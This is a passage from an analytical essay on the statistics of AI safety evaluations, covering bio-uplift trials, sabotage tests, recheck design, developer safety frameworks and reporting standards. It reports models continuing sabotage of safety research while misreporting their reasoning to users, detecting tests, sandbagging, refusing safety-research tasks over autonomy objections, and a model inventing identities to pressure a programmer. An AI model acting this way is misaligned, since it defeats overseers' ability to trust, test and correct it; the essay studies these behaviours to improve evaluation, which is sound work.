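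Active Site's trial passes easily if the margin is a fivefold increase, but not if it is a doubling. To pass with a margin of a doubling, a trial with a 6.6% success rate would need roughly 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of passing when AI makes no difference.

Statistics can't determine which margin is right, because that depends on how much harm the extra ability would do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. By that estimate, the trial gave some real reassurance about the models of mid-2025. A government that considered a 50% rise in risk unacceptable would need a stricter margin and a larger trial.

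### Hints in the other outcomes

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Those with AI also finished that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without (p = 0.025).

This is weak evidence on its own. Cell culture was one of four secondary outcomes, and dividing the significance threshold by four would lower it from 0.05 to 0.0125. Hong and colleagues decided against this correction because each task involved a different skill. Leaving out people who missed sessions also weakens the random assignment, since those who stay may differ between the groups.

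Partial progress is more suggestive. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The 22 comparisons are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones. In a statistical model that accounted for how far each person got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

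After seeing how few people had finished, they also decided to pool all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the main outcome's by coincidence.) This estimate uses more data, but it assumes the tasks are similar enough for results on one to improve the estimates for the others.

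Hong and colleagues concluded that the models "did not substantially increase" completion but were associated with a modest benefit. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* likewise reported no significant advantage on the most demanding measure and "a positive trend" overall. A modest benefit seems the best guess. If a doubling counts as substantial, "did not substantially increase" is a little too strong for the main outcome.

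There are also reasons to think people could have got more from the models. Forty percent of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that AI could do. By the time they published, developers had released stronger models.

### Earlier and later trials

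OpenAI had faced the same difficulty in January 2024 with *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation*. It recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students to answer written questions about biological threats, some with the internet alone and some with GPT-4 as well. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students averaged 0.25 points higher. OpenAI reported that none of the gains was statistically significant, though it still thought GPT-4 might help experts find information.

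The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that OpenAI's correction for multiple tests was too strict in this case, and that the experts' gain in accuracy would have been significant without it. The usual method, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, for the same reason that physicists apply a trials factor.

The correction makes real effects much harder to detect in small groups. Suppose each group has 25 people and AI improves scores by half a standard deviation. A single test at the 5% level would detect this about 41% of the time. With a correction for ten tests, the chance falls to about 13%. OpenAI's correction was a defensible way to avoid announcing that GPT-4 helps when it doesn't. But for someone who wanted to know whether GPT-4 was safe, the correction made a reassuring answer more likely whether or not the model was dangerous.

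A later study of work done entirely on a computer, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks where a comparison was possible. The models alone often did better still, so the beginners were not getting the most out of them.

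This result does not contradict the laboratory trial, although the two intervals do not overlap. One ratio measures accuracy on computer-based tasks, and the other measures completion of a series of practical tasks. The results plausibly differ because AI supplies knowledge better than manual skill, and the laboratory tasks needed both.

Developers have other evidence. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an October 2026 reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has strong biological safeguards partly because of "concerning results in bio uplift trials". The reply suggests that newer models help more, but outsiders would need the size of the effect and its uncertainty interval to compare it with the 2025 trial.

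### No sabotage in 297 scenarios

Some safety tests produce no events at all. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK AI Security Institute tested how four Claude models would behave if a company used them as research assistants. The 297 simulated scenarios each gave the model a research task to carry out without supervision. They varied in the purpose and method of the research, and in whether it threatened the model's own continued operation. The institute found no case in which a model started sabotaging the work unprompted.

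An observed rate of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. Evaluators need about 3/p runs for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour with a low rate p at least once. Conversely, n independent runs without any sabotage give a 95% upper limit on p of approximately

3/n,

which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 297 scenarios, the limit is 1%. A model with a rate of 0.1% would get through all 297 without an incident 74% of the time, yet in a million real tasks it would commit about 1,000 acts of sabotage. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs.

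Combining the four models' results would give a limit of about 0.25%, but only on their average rate. One model could have a rate close to 1% while the others had none.

The 1% figure also assumes that the scenarios are independent and that the evaluators catch every act of sabotage. Neither assumption is safe. The scenarios reuse a limited number of purposes and methods, so a model that behaves well in one will probably behave well in similar ones. If the evaluators catch only half of all sabotage, the limit doubles. The table shows the effect of some invented values.

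| Separate situations | Share of sabotage caught | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 297 | all | 1% |
| 297 | half | 2% |
| 30 | all | about 10% |
| 30 | half | about 19% |

Even the right limit would apply only to situations like those tested. One of the four models belongs to the same family as Mythos 5, which went far outside its instructions in the July hacking exercise.

### Would the evaluators have noticed?

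The institute used AI models to grade the transcripts, with people reviewing them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier round, which also found no confirmed sabotage, the researchers had no true cases of sabotage with which to tune the grader. The grader flagged a few transcripts, and the reviewers judged every flagged one they read to be a false alarm. But reviewing flagged transcripts does not show how much sabotage the grader missed.

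In that round, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Opus 4.5 often refused the tasks, for example because they objected to research that would reduce a model's autonomy. A model that refuses a task cannot covertly sabotage it, so these runs add little evidence. In the later round, the newest models almost never refused, so their clean record is more informative. But in the full report on that round, Kirk, Souly and colleagues found that all four models sometimes completed only part of a task. It can be hard to tell whether a poor attempt was deliberate.

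The later round included a second test that partly checks the grading. The evaluators gave each model a history in which an assistant had already begun to sabotage the research and recorded whether the model continued the sabotage.

| Model | Continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

The graders could evidently recognise sabotage in at least some transcripts, although it is easier to spot when the history already contains it. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage after a history that included reasoning about it, its own reasoning did not match its account to the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview was therefore the least likely of these models to reveal what it was doing, and it was also the most likely to continue the sabotage. The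 institute does not know how continuing sabotage relates to starting it, and a company's model would rarely be given such a history unless it took over another model's work.

A more serious problem is that the models may behave better when they detect that they are being tested. The institute found that all four could reliably distinguish its scenarios from real use when asked to. This does not show that they did so unprompted or acted on it, but Kirk and colleagues report that a preview version of Opus 4.7, which showed no sabotage in either test, said unusually often without being asked that it might be in a test.

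Souly and colleagues had tried to make the simulation realistic by copying the tools and message formats of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. On ordinary programming tasks, models did little better than chance at telling simulated transcripts from real ones, and the best was right 62% of the time. But they could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, often because the subject matter was sensitive. Better software would not solve this, since few real tasks resemble the dangerous ones that evaluators most want to test.

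More runs do not help either. Souly and colleagues raise the possibility that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident of escaping detection. Such a model could pass 30,000 scenarios as easily as 297. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.01% on its sabotage rate in tests, but that limit would not apply elsewhere.

### METR's doubts about a low-risk finding

Developers combine null results like these into broader claims about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues step by step that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm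 from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

In October, METR published an outside assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They did not think Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training established that the risk was low. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

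That last doubt is about statistical power, but nobody can calculate power here as Hong and colleagues did for their trial. They could specify the success rates that AI might produce and calculate how often the trial would detect a difference. For hidden misalignment, there is no agreed account of how a dangerous model would score on the tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that training has taught models to do well on them.

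Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their limited access is also a reason for caution about their criticisms, since Anthropic may have had evidence that it did not include in the report.

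If low risk depends mainly on limited capabilities, the conclusion has to be revisited as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on limited capabilities when it agreed that the risk from earlier models was low. A year later, METR had much fuller access to the company's data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up AI research. It again judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July to be low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

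## When should a result trigger a recheck, and when should one act first?

A developer acts on incomplete evidence whether it releases a model after a reassuring test or holds one back after an alarming test. Waiting for five-sigma evidence would often take so long that the model would be obsolete.

Physicists require five sigma to announce a discovery, but not to report or recheck a result. ATLAS and CMS reported the 750 GeV excess at global significances of about two sigma or less, and they rechecked it because the collider was going to produce more data anyway. Whether to report a result, recheck it or act as if it were true are separate decisions, and people treat them as one when they make five sigma the standard for taking a result seriously.

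Reporting a result takes little effort, so evaluators can report weak results as long as they call them weak. A recheck is worth the effort if its outcome could change what someone does. Whether to act depends on how much harm the action might prevent.

Unlike collider physicists, AI evaluators have no schedule that guarantees more data. A *replication trigger* is a condition, set in advance, under which someone must recheck a result by a stated date. For example, a laboratory might decide that if a model takes a forbidden action in any run of a test, a named team will run the test 50 more times within two weeks.

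### The probability at which a precaution pays

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent harm L if the hazard is real. If the probability that the hazard is real is p, doing nothing has an expected cost of pL. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

p > C / L.

If acting means a loss of 1 and not acting risks a harm of 50, the threshold for acting is a 2% probability of harm. Someone who insisted on being 95% sure before acting would accept an expected harm of up to 47.5 to avoid a loss of 1.

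The p in this rule is the probability of the hazard given the data, not the p-value. Suppose an evaluator thinks a hazard has a 1% chance of being real, and then gets a test result with a p-value of 0.05. By Fowlie's limit, that result can multiply the odds by at most about 2.5, which would raise the probability to about 2.5%. The hazard probably isn't real, but the precaution could still be worth taking.

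L should include only the harm that the precaution would prevent. If the precaution would prevent only half the harm, the threshold doubles to 4%. For a temporary precaution, such as delaying a release during a recheck, both C and L should cover only the time the precaution is in place.

The rule is hard to apply to a catastrophe that has never happened, because nobody can measure p or L precisely. If L is a million times C, a one-in-a-million chance is enough to justify acting, and almost any disaster scenario could meet that standard. The rule is most useful for small precautions that are easy to reverse. A developer considering such a precaution needs to know only whether p is above 2%, not whether it is 5% or 40%.

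### What the companies have promised

The main AI companies publish frameworks for responding to signs of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical threshold for each. OpenAI runs automated tests often and sets *indicative thresholds* for them, scores suggesting that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Reaching an indicative threshold leads to "deep dives", slower and more expensive tests that check the automated ones. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group can ask for further evaluation or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

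The consequences of reaching a threshold are stricter than the rules for rechecking. OpenAI may not release a model with a High capability until it has adequate safeguards. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company must halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind sets *alert thresholds* below its critical levels to warn that a model could reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level, consults experts as needed and draws up a response plan. If the company decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.

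Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on deadlines. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it decides that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Anthropic does not say in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because it thinks AI is developing too quickly for that.

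| Company | What sets it off | What must happen | Deadline | Rerun required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated test suggests that a model may have reached a capability threshold | Deeper tests; safety group advises, leadership decides | none stated | no |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches an alert threshold | The company assesses the risk and makes a response plan | none stated | no |
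| Anthropic | A released model is significantly more capable than those already analysed | The company publishes a risk analysis | on release | no |
| Anthropic | A model in internal use poses significantly greater risks | The company publishes a risk analysis | 30 days | no |

None of these is a complete trigger for replication. OpenAI's deep dives come closest to a recheck but have no deadline. Anthropic sets a deadline for publishing an analysis, but that analysis need not include a new test.

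The triggers also depend mostly on how capable a model is, so a surprising result may not set one off. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named, measurable dangers. Few people would have thought to list what Mythos 5 did in July 2026, when it invented identities to pressure a volunteer programmer. A more general trigger could cover any serious action outside a model's instructions, even one that nobody had predicted.

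### Acting when a hazard cannot be ruled out

In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger safeguards called ASL-3, according to MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). They include software that screens prompts and answers for help with weapons, rewards for people who find ways around that software, and tighter security for the model. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models were dangerous enough to require these safeguards. It could no longer rule this out for its new model, Claude Opus 4, so it acted without having established that the model was that dangerous.

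That summer, beginners in Active Site's trial did no better at the core laboratory tasks with AI than without it. Anthropic may still have been right to act, because the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate, and Anthropic had to decide before anyone had run it. If a danger has a 5% chance of being real, a precaution against it will turn out to be unnecessary 19 times out of 20, even when taking it was the right decision.

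OpenAI was in a similar position with Astra, a model it was still developing. On the night of 6 August 2026, it concluded from expert assessments and a few days of preliminary test results that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at this level can, for example, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help.

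OpenAI reported a preliminary result and acted on it before confirming it. The company restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, monitored everything it did as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter security rules. It kept testing the model, and 25 days after the first announcement, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. After an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal tests, OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). By the rule above, a pause this disruptive is justified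 at a low probability only if the possible harm is very large.

A developer might also delay a release because a model did badly in alignment tests, even though this would not prove that the model would harm anyone. The developer could release the model later if further tests were reassuring, but could not undo any harm the model did after release.

If developers act whenever they cannot rule out a hazard, temporary precautions tend to become permanent, because developers can rule out less as models improve. In a February 2026 note on its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it liked. It had therefore promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not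 the model crossed the threshold. Such a standing precaution works well when it is a report, which takes fairly little work, but would be much harder to justify if it were a pause.

Anthropic has since paused as well. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The company was responding to the pace of development rather than to a single test result.

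### A recheck that knows when to stop

Suppose a model does something forbidden in one run, and its developer wants to know whether this happens in about 1% of runs, which it would tolerate, or about 8%, which it would not. (The pooled rate in the UK AI Security Institute's July exercise was 8.2%.) A *sequential test* weighs the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough. It works like this:

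1. Before the recheck, write down the two rates, what counts as a failure and when to stop.
2. Set the evidence to 1.
3. After each failure, multiply the evidence by 0.08/0.01, or 8. After each clean run, multiply it by 0.92/0.99, or about 0.93.
4. If the evidence reaches 20, stop and conclude that the rate is closer to 8%. If it falls to 1/20, stop and conclude that it is closer to 1%.

The multipliers are likelihood ratios. A failure is eight times as probable if the rate is 8% as if it is 1%, and a clean run is slightly less probable. After f failures and c clean runs, the evidence is

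8^f × (0.92/0.99)^c.

| Results so far | Evidence | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 failures in 10 runs | 36 | stop: closer to 8% |
| 1 failure in 41 runs | 0.43 | continue |
| No failures in 41 runs | 0.049 | stop: closer to 1% |
| 1 failure in 71 runs | 0.047 | stop: closer to 1% |

A second failure ends the test if it comes by the 17th run.

Checking an ordinary p-value after every run and stopping as soon as it falls below 0.05 would produce far too many false alarms. The sequential test avoids this problem. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

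0.01 × 8 + 0.99 × (0.92/0.99) = 1,

so the evidence does not grow on average, however long the test continues. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20. By the same argument, a model with a rate of 8% has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being cleared.

The test takes about 35 runs on average if the rate is 8% and 55 if it is 1%. A test with a fixed number of runs would need 77 to keep both kinds of error below 5%.

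These guarantees depend on several assumptions, most importantly that the runs are independent. If a few scenarios cause all the failures, two failures in the same scenario are little more informative than one, and multiplying by 8 twice exaggerates the evidence. Using a new scenario for each run helps, as does preventing later agents from finding accounts that an earlier one left behind, which happened in the July exercise.

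The developer must also choose the two rates before seeing the new results. If it chose the higher rate to match the data, the evidence would look stronger than it was. It must also exclude the failure that prompted the recheck, because there would have been no recheck without it. Finally, the grader has to recognise failures.

The test can only support one of the two stated rates. If the true rate is about 3.4%, the evidence doesn't tend to move towards either limit, so the test may take a long time and could end either way. The plan should set a maximum number of runs and specify what happens if the test reaches it. Rarer behaviours also take longer to test. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.8% takes 427 runs if there are no failures.

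### When the recheck ends and the precaution doesn't

A recheck can reasonably end at a limit of 1/20, but that may be too early to end a precaution. Suppose the harm of 50 occurs only if the rate is 8%, and the developer initially thinks both rates are equally likely. After 41 clean runs, the probability of the higher rate is still about 5%, above the 2% threshold for acting. That probability falls below 2% after 54 clean runs.

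If the developer initially gives the higher rate only a 10% chance, 24 clean runs are enough. But 10% is also above the 2% threshold, so the developer should take the precaution before the recheck begins and lift it once the probability falls below 2%.

### Designing the recheck

The right recheck depends on what might have gone wrong the first time.

| Possible problem | Recheck that would reveal it |
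|---|---|
| Lucky or unlucky answers | Same questions, fresh samples |
| Unrepresentative or leaked questions | Fresh questions |
| A faulty prompt, harness or grader | A second team with its own software |
| An unusual training run | New models trained with different seeds |
| A change in the model since the first test | The original checkpoint |

Sampling the model again on the same test is the easiest recheck, but often the least informative. It would have been enough to catch the problem with the Open-RS models, whose reported gains disappeared when other researchers averaged more runs. But the Qwen model had probably already seen the MATH-500 test, and more samples would not have helped with that.

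Because of the winner's curse, the recheck should also be large enough to detect a smaller effect than the first result showed. In the first example of an AI evaluation, the newer checkpoint scored 76% and the older one scored 70%. If the two checkpoints answer different questions, a recheck needs about 855 questions for each to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point gap. It needs about 3,550 for each to have the same chance of detecting a three-point gap, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the amount of data needed.

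The same applies to failure rates. A model with a true failure rate of 3% has a 29% chance of completing 41 runs without a failure and passing the test above. A developer worried about rates that low could test 1% against 4% instead, which takes 98 clean runs.

A deadline prevents people from postponing a recheck indefinitely, but a tight one can make the work worse. Anthropic said in 2024 that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month limit and that the extra time had improved them. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Two weeks may be enough for an automated test but far too short for a trial with volunteers. Keeping a precaution in place until the recheck is finished also gives the developer a reason not to delay.

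Finally, a second team needs access to the model that produced the result, and the developer may already have replaced that model. Developers could keep retired checkpoints and, instead of publishing them, let outside teams run them under supervision. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint's files so that a second team can confirm it has the right one.

### The call for hostile replication

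Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes the stricter rule that any major safety claim should have at least one independent, hostile replication, in which another team assumes the claim is wrong and tries to prove that it is. Researchers should treat a claim as provisional until it has survived such a replication.

The full requirement applies to claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures, and to claims used to justify releasing a model. For ordinary research findings, publishing what others would need to replicate the work is enough. Physicists usually demand rechecks of exciting results, whereas Navaie mostly demands them for reassuring ones. Navaie's emphasis makes sense if false reassurance is the more dangerous mistake.

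Navaie supports the proposal with a pilot study of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, so the 95% interval for the share of papers that do is 0% to 28%. The study probably underestimates how much checking happens, because a paper can rarely cite a replication that came after it. The original paper on emergent misalignment, for example, could not have cited the later studies that confirmed it.

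A second sample, of eight papers, gives weaker support than Navaie suggests. Navaie's text describes the scores for independent verification as near zero in every group of papers, but the results table shows averages of 0.75, 1 and 1 out of 2 in three of the four groups, where 1 means that some of the practice was present. Independent checks seem uncommon, but these samples are too small to show how uncommon they are.

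### Objections to compulsory rechecks

The most practical objection to rechecking is that it takes time and money. Rerunning a benchmark may take an afternoon, whereas the physicists needed months of new collisions. But 41 attempts at an eight-hour agent task use 328 hours of computing, even if they all run at once. Human trials are far more expensive. Active Site's trial would have needed at least 500 volunteers, instead of 153, to detect a doubling reliably. Requiring a full repeat of every trial would probably lead to fewer trials.

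Less demanding checks can replace some of this work. When the UK AI Security Institute rechecked the July incident, it started the model from a point shortly before the attack instead of repeating the whole exercise. A laboratory could also reserve full rechecks for results that would change a decision, in line with Navaie's graded requirements.

Navaie concedes that a laboratory that adopted strict rules alone would be at a disadvantage to less careful rivals. Commitments to pause have already raised this problem. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. In its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer could leave the least careful ones to set the pace, and it stopped promising to meet its industry-wide recommendations on its own. To share the burden, Navaie suggests that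 conferences could require independent checks before they accept safety papers, and funders could set aside 5% to 10% of their safety budgets to pay for the checks.

Compulsory rechecks would delay warnings if researchers had to finish them before publishing, so the obligation to recheck should start when they report the result. UK AISI reported the July incident before it could say how common the behaviour was, and OpenAI announced its concern about Astra within a day.

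Developers can also game fixed thresholds. A developer that knows a score of 50% will trigger expensive tests can use a weak prompt, stop trying to raise the score once the model reaches 48%, or move the threshold. Google DeepMind's rule for changing alert thresholds is legitimate in purpose, since a threshold may turn out to be far below the dangerous level. But the company makes that judgement itself, and frontierrisk criticises the framework in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Abuse would be easier to spot if every change to a threshold were publicly recorded with the reason for it.

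A model may also hold back on a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI plans to respond by finding a way of testing that overcomes this, or by assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to find out what a model can do as a lower bound. A high score can therefore show that a capability exists, but testing should not stop because of a low score.

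Laboratories could also game Navaie's graded requirements by presenting their strongest claims as ones that need less checking. To prevent this, Navaie suggests using a lottery to choose some safety claims for independent checks. If the lottery picked one claim in five, a laboratory with ten unsound claims would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked. The check would still have to be good enough to find the problem.

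The most serious objection to rerunning a test is that it can repeat the original mistake and make people more confident in it. OPERA measured its neutrinos again with the same loose cable, and models would have failed the impossible River Crossing puzzles on every rerun. Reassuring results can be wrong in the same way. Anthropic found that some of its early evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. More runs would have given a more precise estimate of a score that was possibly too low. For a result that matters, at least one recheck should therefore come from people who did not design the first test and who are free to change the prompts, the software and the grader.

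## What should the report of an evaluation contain?

The ATLAS paper on the 750 GeV excess, *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV*, gives both the local significance of 3.9 sigma and the global significance of 2.1 sigma in its abstract. It states the range of masses and widths behind the global figure, and adds that the limited number of simulations made that figure uncertain by 0.05 sigma. It also describes ATLAS's cross-checks, including a comparison of the events near 750 GeV with those at slightly lower and higher masses, and reports how poorly some versions of the particle fitted ATLAS's 8 TeV data. CMS asked for more data in its own paper that June.

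This careful reporting did not prevent the wave of follow-up papers. Theorists weren't misled, since they had known from December that the global significance was only about two sigma. A more careful paper would not have changed what they stood to gain by writing about the excess.

Good reporting made the excess easier to check. Buckley could combine the ATLAS and CMS results because both had published their histograms. When the 2016 data arrived, physicists already knew which mass to look at and how large the signal should be.

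The ATLAS paper also has a weakness that more care in June could not have prevented. The *Journal of High Energy Physics* published it in September 2016, a month after the excess had disappeared, but the abstract doesn't mention the new data. Someone who finds the paper today has to know to look elsewhere for the outcome.

### What the standards ask for

The most detailed public standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote after consulting 23 experts. It covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological risks in the reports that developers publish with new models. For each benchmark, a report must give a confidence interval or similar measure and, for full credit, the number of runs. It must include results under other important test conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, or state that nobody tested them. It must also state what evidence would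 have changed the developer's conclusion about risk and, for full credit, whether the developer had preregistered this. The checklist includes a forecast of how the model's performance might improve, but not an update to that forecast once more results are in.

NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks is voluntary too. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's main reporting practices as analysing uncertainty, sharing data and transcripts, and qualifying claims. The draft lets evaluators choose the number of attempts at each question by weighing cost against precision. The Princeton researchers want it to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to warn that a single run does not establish a reliable capability. They point out that an agent with a 70% success rate may fail the same tasks every time or different ones each time. Users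 can avoid the tasks it fails only if they are the same every time, and a single run cannot show whether they are.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the EU, comes closest to asking for a full record of the search. Its *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators who adjust a test as they go to document every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

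The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is less specific. An appendix requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result is sound for the test itself), external validity (it carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. Developers who sign the code also agree to update the report they send to the EU's AI Office if their reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable no longer hold.

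The state laws are binding, but they concern incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These deadlines apply to notifying the authorities, not to repeating a test. California's law does not treat a model's deception of its developer as an incident if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

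| | Number of runs | Uncertainty | Failed or unreported tests | Later update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | yes, for full credit | yes | partly (other test conditions) | no |
| NIST draft | yes, as a test setting | yes | partly (results for each question) | not among its main reporting practices |
| EU code | implied by reproducibility | implied by validity | not specified | yes |
| California and New York | no | no | no | deadline for the first report only |

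Most of these reporting rules are poorly suited to a finding like the UK AI Security Institute's from July 2026, in which a model attacked a real project during a hacking exercise. STREAM does not cover hacking. The international guidance leaves out agent tasks, for which it refers readers elsewhere, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. So the rules are most detailed for benchmarks, which are also the easiest tests to rerun.

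### How well do developers comply?

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 23 criteria from STREAM. Sixteen of the criteria were at least partly met by at least one report. Each report met far fewer on its own, even on its best benchmark. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Opus 4 report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19. None of the three reports specified what results would have changed its conclusions.

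An example in the audit shows how much a missing explanation can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. It had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. When the test's designers later asked both models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI named the version it used but didn't explain that this version might be too easy to separate the two models.

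All three auditors had helped to write STREAM, and the developers had published their reports before it existed. Reed and colleagues also chose companies that were unusually open, and their impression is that reports have become more detailed. The audit is therefore a starting point for measuring compliance and provides little evidence about reports in late 2026.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger audit, of about 102,000 public benchmark results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%.

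Some of those 94 differences are probably due to chance, because the 5% threshold is the same however many questions a test has. The figures also cover only what reached the public databases, so a setting missing there may be in the original paper. The field for a link to a preregistered plan was empty for every benchmark, but Reuel and colleagues had only just created their reporting format. Even so, independent checks of published scores are clearly rare.

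### A model report for a single-run finding

Suppose a developer gives an AI agent an office task 40 times, and in one run the agent uses a colleague's password without permission. The report below and all its numbers are invented. The last column shows whether each field comes from an existing standard or is a proposal based on the physics case.

| Field | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and type | The agent can use a password without permission. Existence claim; no claim about ordinary use. | claim: existing; type: proposal |
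| Runs and events | 40 runs of one checkpoint with one prompt; 1 event | existing |
| Interval | 2.5% of runs on this task (95% interval 0.4% to 13%) | existing |
| What else was tried | Two other office tasks, 40 runs each, no events; 3 runs abandoned when the browser crashed | partly existing |
| Known confounds | The password was in a shared file. In 12 of the 40 runs, the agent wrote that it might be in a test. | existing |
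| Status | Unreplicated | proposal |
| Replication trigger | Any unauthorised use of a password (condition set before the test). A second team then runs up to 150 new scenarios. | proposal |
| Deadline | 14 days after publication | proposal |
| Transcripts | The developer keeps all 123; an outside institute holds copies. | partly existing |

STREAM already asks for the runs and the interval. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advice from a Canadian government department, asks for caveats and limitations, which should include confounds. It also asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, a sensible tenth field when a developer tests its own model.

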